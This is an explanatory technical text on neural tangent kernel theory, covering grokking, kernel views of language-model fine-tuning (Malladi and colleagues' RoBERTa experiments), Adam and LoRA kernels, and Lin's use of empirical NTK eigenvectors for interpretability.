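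Kumar and colleagues' main example is a two-layer network that learns a polynomial by plain gradient descent. It groks without weight decay, which some other explanations of grokking require. Their explanation requires a network that starts out lazy, with an initial kernel poorly aligned with the target. It also requires a dataset large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but small enough for the initial kernel to fit the training labels without predicting new ones. Changing the output multiplier changes the rate of feature learning, and with it the delay before the network generalizes. They also present evidence for the same transition from lazy training to feature learning on MNIST and in one-layer transformers.

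Recursive feature machines reproduce the delay without gradient descent on a network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 553 pictures of aeroplanes and trucks, with a small star in one corner whose colour indicated the class. The network's test accuracy was about 80% when its training accuracy reached nearly 100%, and later rose to 99.4% as its first layer came to emphasize the star. The feature machine fitted the training set perfectly in every round, while its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100%. In the four-point example above, the fit is also exact throughout, while the prediction at $(1,3)$ climbs from 0.12 to 0.99. In these feature machines, the late improvement can come only from the changing kernel, because the training error is already zero. The evidence for networks is less direct, since the kernel and the fitted function change together.

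## Applying kernel results to language models

Developers usually pretrain a language model from random weights to predict words in a very large body of text, then fine-tune the pretrained weights on a narrower task, often with far fewer examples. A kernel fixed at random initialization describes pretraining poorly, since pretraining builds the representations that later tasks use. A kernel description of fine-tuning has more support, but it uses the empirical NTK of the pretrained network, which depends on the pretrained weights as well as the architecture.

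### Pretraining has to change the kernel

The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* contends that a network with a fixed kernel can transfer what it has learned to a new task only to the extent that the new task is the same as the old one. The regression formula shows why. Suppose a lazy network has learned a function $f_1$ and then trains to completion on new inputs $X$ with labels $y$. It ends at

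$$f_2(x)=f_1(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(y-f_1(X)\bigr).$$

The kernel here is still the one from random initialization. The first task affects training on the new labels only through the starting function $f_1$, which helps if it is close to those labels and hurts if it isn't.

If the two-layer ReLU network on the circle has learned $\sqrt2\cos4\varphi$ perfectly and is then trained on the same wave with its sign reversed, the new labels differ from its starting function by twice the wave. Its squared error after nine or ten new examples is therefore about 1.48, four times the 0.37 it would reach starting from zero. A network that had learned features for frequency 4 would only need to reverse the signs of its output weights.

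Pretrained language models don't behave like lazy networks. Developers routinely fine-tune them with a new output layer, and a few dozen examples can be enough even though the starting function carries no information about the labels. That is hard to explain unless pretraining changed the features. This argument rules out only a fixed kernel, not infinite width, because infinitely wide networks can learn reusable features under μP, as explained in the section on lazy and rich training.

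The post's author is also "pretty sure" that a fixed kernel can't act as a simplicity prior over a large class of functions. Whether this is right depends on what simplicity means, since a fully connected kernel can favour low-degree functions but doesn't favour functions for having short descriptions. It also ranks only functions of the raw inputs. Someone who argues that language models favour certain behaviours because wide networks favour low-degree functions would have to show that this ranking still holds after pretraining, and the evidence on transfer suggests that it doesn't.

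Kernel regression can't be run on a pretraining dataset to settle the matter, because with a trillion tokens the kernel matrix would have $10^{24}$ entries. The post acknowledges that researchers have tried kernels less on difficult problems because the resources required grow as the square of the number of examples. Simon and colleagues count kernel regression among the solvable cases of deep learning, which they compare to the hydrogen atom in physics, a simple system that gives intuition about complicated ones.

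### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why fine-tuning more than 100 million parameters on a couple of dozen examples doesn't lead to overfitting. They used RoBERTa-base, a model of about 125 million parameters pretrained to fill in masked words. Their 14 classification tasks included judging sentiment, sorting questions and news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it. For each task they drew five training sets, with either 16 or 64 examples per class.

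Most of the experiments turned the task into a fill-in-the-blank problem. For sentiment, the input was the review followed by a short phrase with a masked word, and the model's scores for words such as "great" and "terrible" were compared. The kernel was computed from the gradients of these scores at the pretrained weights. The table compares the average accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with that of regression using this kernel.

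| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuned, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 88.5% | 88.6% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| News topic (AG News) | 84.2% | 82.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Question type (TREC) | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 65.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
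| Question answered by sentence (QNLI) | 62.1% | 60.1% | 72.8% | 67.3% |

According to the paper's summary, the kernel did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. The count drops to 10 if the kernel must come within 10% of fine-tuning at both dataset sizes.

The kernel view partly answers the question about overfitting, because the learnability budget doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With 32 examples, regression on one output has a total learnability of at most 32. It can therefore do well only if the labels lie mostly along a few leading eigenfunctions of the pretrained kernel, or if the pretrained model already predicts them. On the sentiment tasks the second condition holds too, since the model did much better than chance before any fine-tuning.

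On five of the six tasks that involve pairs of sentences, the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel widened in fine-tuning's favour from 16 to 64 examples per class. On SNLI, the kernel needed 64 examples per class to reach the accuracy that fine-tuning had with 16. Results at two dataset sizes can't establish that the scaling exponents differ, but they are a reason not to extend the few-shot results to larger datasets.

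### What the prompt contributes

The kernel did much worse without a prompt. In place of the prompt, Malladi and colleagues added a new output layer, trained it alone, and then fine-tuned the whole model. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 without one.

Their explanation is that a good prompt makes the task a special case of pretraining, so the model starts close to the right answer. This matches the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, under which training is lazy if the output has to change only a little. The one-unit network $f(x)=vwx$ shows the same effect without an output multiplier. Suppose pretraining ends at $v=w=1$. If fine-tuning has to fit the label 1.1 at $x=1$, the kernel $v^2+w^2$ at that input grows from 2 to 2.2. If it has to fit the label 4, both weights end at 2 and the kernel grows to 8.

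Malladi and colleagues proved a theorem about when fine-tuning a very wide pretrained network follows a kernel. They call a task natural if, with its prompt included, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output goes to zero on every example as the pretrained network gets wider. Under some conditions on the architecture, which transformers can satisfy, fine-tuning on a natural task follows the kernel at the pretrained weights, however much pretraining changed the features. This assumption about the task is strong, because an infinitely wide model that already solves the task perfectly has nothing left to learn from fine-tuning. The theorem is therefore best read as describing small corrections to a model that is nearly right.

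The assumption that a task is natural can be partly tested without training, by checking whether the derivative is smaller in the wider of two pretrained models. A natural task must pass this test, but passing doesn't prove that a task is natural.

### How closely fine-tuning follows the kernel

Equal accuracy doesn't show that fine-tuning follows the kernel, so Malladi and colleagues also measured the weights and gradients directly. They set three criteria:

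- Kernel regression reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- A first-order expansion around the pretrained weights, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The average relative distance between the kernel's entries before and after fine-tuning is below 2.

Eight of the 14 tasks met the criteria consistently. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers, which is worthwhile because the thresholds are loose. On QNLI with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 62.1% accuracy and guessing gives about 50%, so a kernel at 56% would pass with less than half of fine-tuning's improvement over guessing. A relative distance of 2 would allow a typical kernel entry to triple, and the criterion doesn't distinguish harmless growth of the whole kernel from a change in its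 shape. Passing means that the initial kernel explains much of what fine-tuning did, which is a weaker condition than the agreement on individual predictions that the earlier diagnostic tests measure.

On AG News, the kernel classified news topics almost as well as the fine-tuned model, but direct measurements showed that fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, did not follow the kernel. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the search over learning rates explains this. Training with a very small rate could probably have solved the task lazily, but the best-performing rate was larger and led to more complicated training.

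Five tasks consistently failed the criteria, which the researchers attribute to the prompts. The prompt for sorting questions by type was only a colon. In two of the entailment tasks, MNLI and SNLI, placing "Maybe" between two sentences often produced ungrammatical text. In the opinion-polarity task, the prompt was meant to follow a full sentence, but many examples were only one or two words long.

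These explanations came after the results, and the entailment tasks don't fit them neatly. On MNLI and SNLI, the pretrained model already did much better than chance, so fine-tuning should have needed to change less, but the kernel did poorly. On QNLI and on RTE, which is also an entailment task, the pretrained model was close to chance and the kernel could match fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues regard this as unexplained. Their theory covers models that generate text from left to right as well as masked ones, but their experiments used a single small masked model on few-shot classification. These experiments give little support to a kernel account of fine-tuning a current chat model on long answers.

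### Adam and low-rank adaptation

The NTK describes gradient descent, while Adam rescales each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. Early in training with a small learning rate, this amounts to keeping only the gradient's sign. A step on the example $x'$ then changes the output at $x$ in proportion to

$$\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_\theta f(x')\bigr).$$

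The sign-based kernel isn't symmetric in its two inputs. If the gradients are $(10,1)$ at $x$ and $(0.1,1)$ at $x'$, the ordinary NTK between them is 2. Under the sign rule, a step on $x'$ moves the output at $x$ by 11, and a step on $x$ moves the output at $x'$ by 1.1. Malladi and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients, and the two versions gave similar accuracy on most tasks. Neither version describes late training, and Littwin and Yang found in 2023 that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

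Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of weights that fine-tuning has to change. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, where $B$ has $k$ columns of random entries and $A$ has $k$ rows and starts at zero. Let $G$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $W$ at one input, and $G'$ the gradient at another. At the start, the gradient for $B$ is zero because $A$ is zero, and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$. The layer's contribution to the kernel changes from $\langle G,G'\rangle$ to

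$$\langle B^\top G,\;B^\top G'\rangle,$$

which has the same average if the entries of $B$ have variance $1/k$. LoRA thus replaces the gradients with random projections of themselves, and random projections roughly preserve inner products.

When an input is compared with itself, the relative error from a single matrix has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{2/k}$, which is 50% for $k=8$ and 12.5% for $k=128$. Errors from different matrices partly cancel, so if 72 matrices contribute equally, the bound for $k=8$ falls to about 6%.

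Malladi and colleagues proved that, with high probability, LoRA with a large enough $k$ has nearly the same kernel on the training examples as full fine-tuning. The two methods reached similar accuracy on several tasks. The proof explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning follows its kernel, so Malladi and colleagues applied it only to SGD with prompts. When LoRA is used to train a model to do something far from what it already does, $A$ doesn't stay near zero and the calculation no longer applies.

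A kernel that approximates fine-tuning can also help identify which training examples mattered. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses regression with the empirical NTK to estimate Shapley values, which measure an example's average effect on a prediction when it is added to different subsets of the training data. Fine-tuning would require a new run for every subset, while kernel regression only requires solving a small system of equations for each one, using kernel entries computed once. This use requires the kernel to predict how the model would change without a given example, which Malladi and colleagues didn't test. A kernel could match fine-tuning's accuracy when both use the full training set and still get those changes wrong.

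### Looking for features in the kernel's eigenvectors

Lin used the empirical NTK for interpretability, the study of how trained networks process their inputs. An eigenvector of the kernel matrix assigns a number to every input in a dataset, just as a feature such as "the next word is a verb" does. Lin conjectured that the leading eigenvectors of a trained network track features that the network has learned. He drew on the empirical NTK hypothesis, the conjecture that regression with the after kernel can approximate the trained network. According to *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, a forum post on the first results, nobody knows in general when that hypothesis holds.

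The first test was a network whose algorithm researchers already knew. It had one hidden layer of 512 units that squared their inputs, and it learned to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 29. After training, the hidden units received waves such as $\cos(2\pi ka/29)$ and $\cos(2\pi kb/29)$. Squaring the sum of these waves creates waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the output layer combined the waves in $a+b$ so that they peaked at the correct answer.

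The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. Each block of 56 is the size of two of the four families of waves, which have 28 members each. The first block matched the waves in $a$ and in $b$, and the second matched those in $a+b$ and $a-b$. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first block scored 27.54 for the waves in $a$, and the second scored 26.53 for those in $a+b$. Random directions scored about 1.8.

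Only the second block is evidence of learning, because the first was already there at initialization. The first comes from how the inputs are encoded. Two inputs have a nonzero inner product only if they share $a$ or share $b$, and the kernel treats all 29 numbers alike on average, so its eigenfunctions are waves for the same reason as on the circle. The second block matched the waves in $a+b$ only weakly at first, and the match improved fastest around epoch 75, when the network began to grok. This agrees with the account of grokking as a delayed change of kernel, though the timing alone isn't enough to tell which change caused the other.

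A small transformer trained on the same problem gave cleaner evidence. These transformers use only a few frequencies, which differ between random initializations and so can't be predicted from the architecture and data. In the run Lin reports, the frequencies were 1 and 12. The top five eigenvectors of the output layer's kernel matched the waves in $a+b$ at those two frequencies with a score of 3.97 out of 4.

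The third test used Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million parameters. Even the gradients are too large to store at this scale. Lin estimates that the gradients for 1,000 inputs, 100 million parameters and 100 outputs would take 40,000 gigabytes. Lin therefore used an iterative method that needs only products of the kernel with vectors. Lin also worked with the 640 coordinates of the final hidden layer instead of the 262,144 words and word fragments in the vocabulary.

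The dataset had 1,024 short passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, chosen so that the next word belonged to one of eight parts of speech. For each of 14 grammatical features of the model's predicted next word, Lin looked for the best match among 25 eigenvectors per layer and compared it with the best match among the same number of principal components, the directions in which the model's activations vary most. Lin scored each match by the probability that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

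| Feature of the predicted word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel was ahead on 13 of the 14 features, with an average lead of 0.034 across all 14. Part of this lead may come from the choice of features. They all describe the word the model is about to produce, and the kernel contains gradients of the model's output, while principal components of the activations don't use the output. A feature that the model uses internally but that isn't reflected in the next word would be a harder test. Lin also notes that the results are correlational, since no experiment changed the model along an eigenvector to see whether its behaviour changed.

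On 25 November, Lin (2026), in *Progress Report*, gave the approach lower priority. The report describes an attempt to explain the modular-addition results with mean-field theory, which replaces a network's many units with their statistical distribution. The attempt included a new analysis of how such a network changes during training. It aimed to learn whether two observations hold more widely: a gap opens in the kernel's spectrum once the network has learned the features, and the eigenvectors rotate towards those features during learning. In modular addition, a researcher can compute the waves and check whether the eigenvectors match them, but in a language model with unknown features, a gap or a rotation would be the main sign that an eigenvector is worth interpreting.
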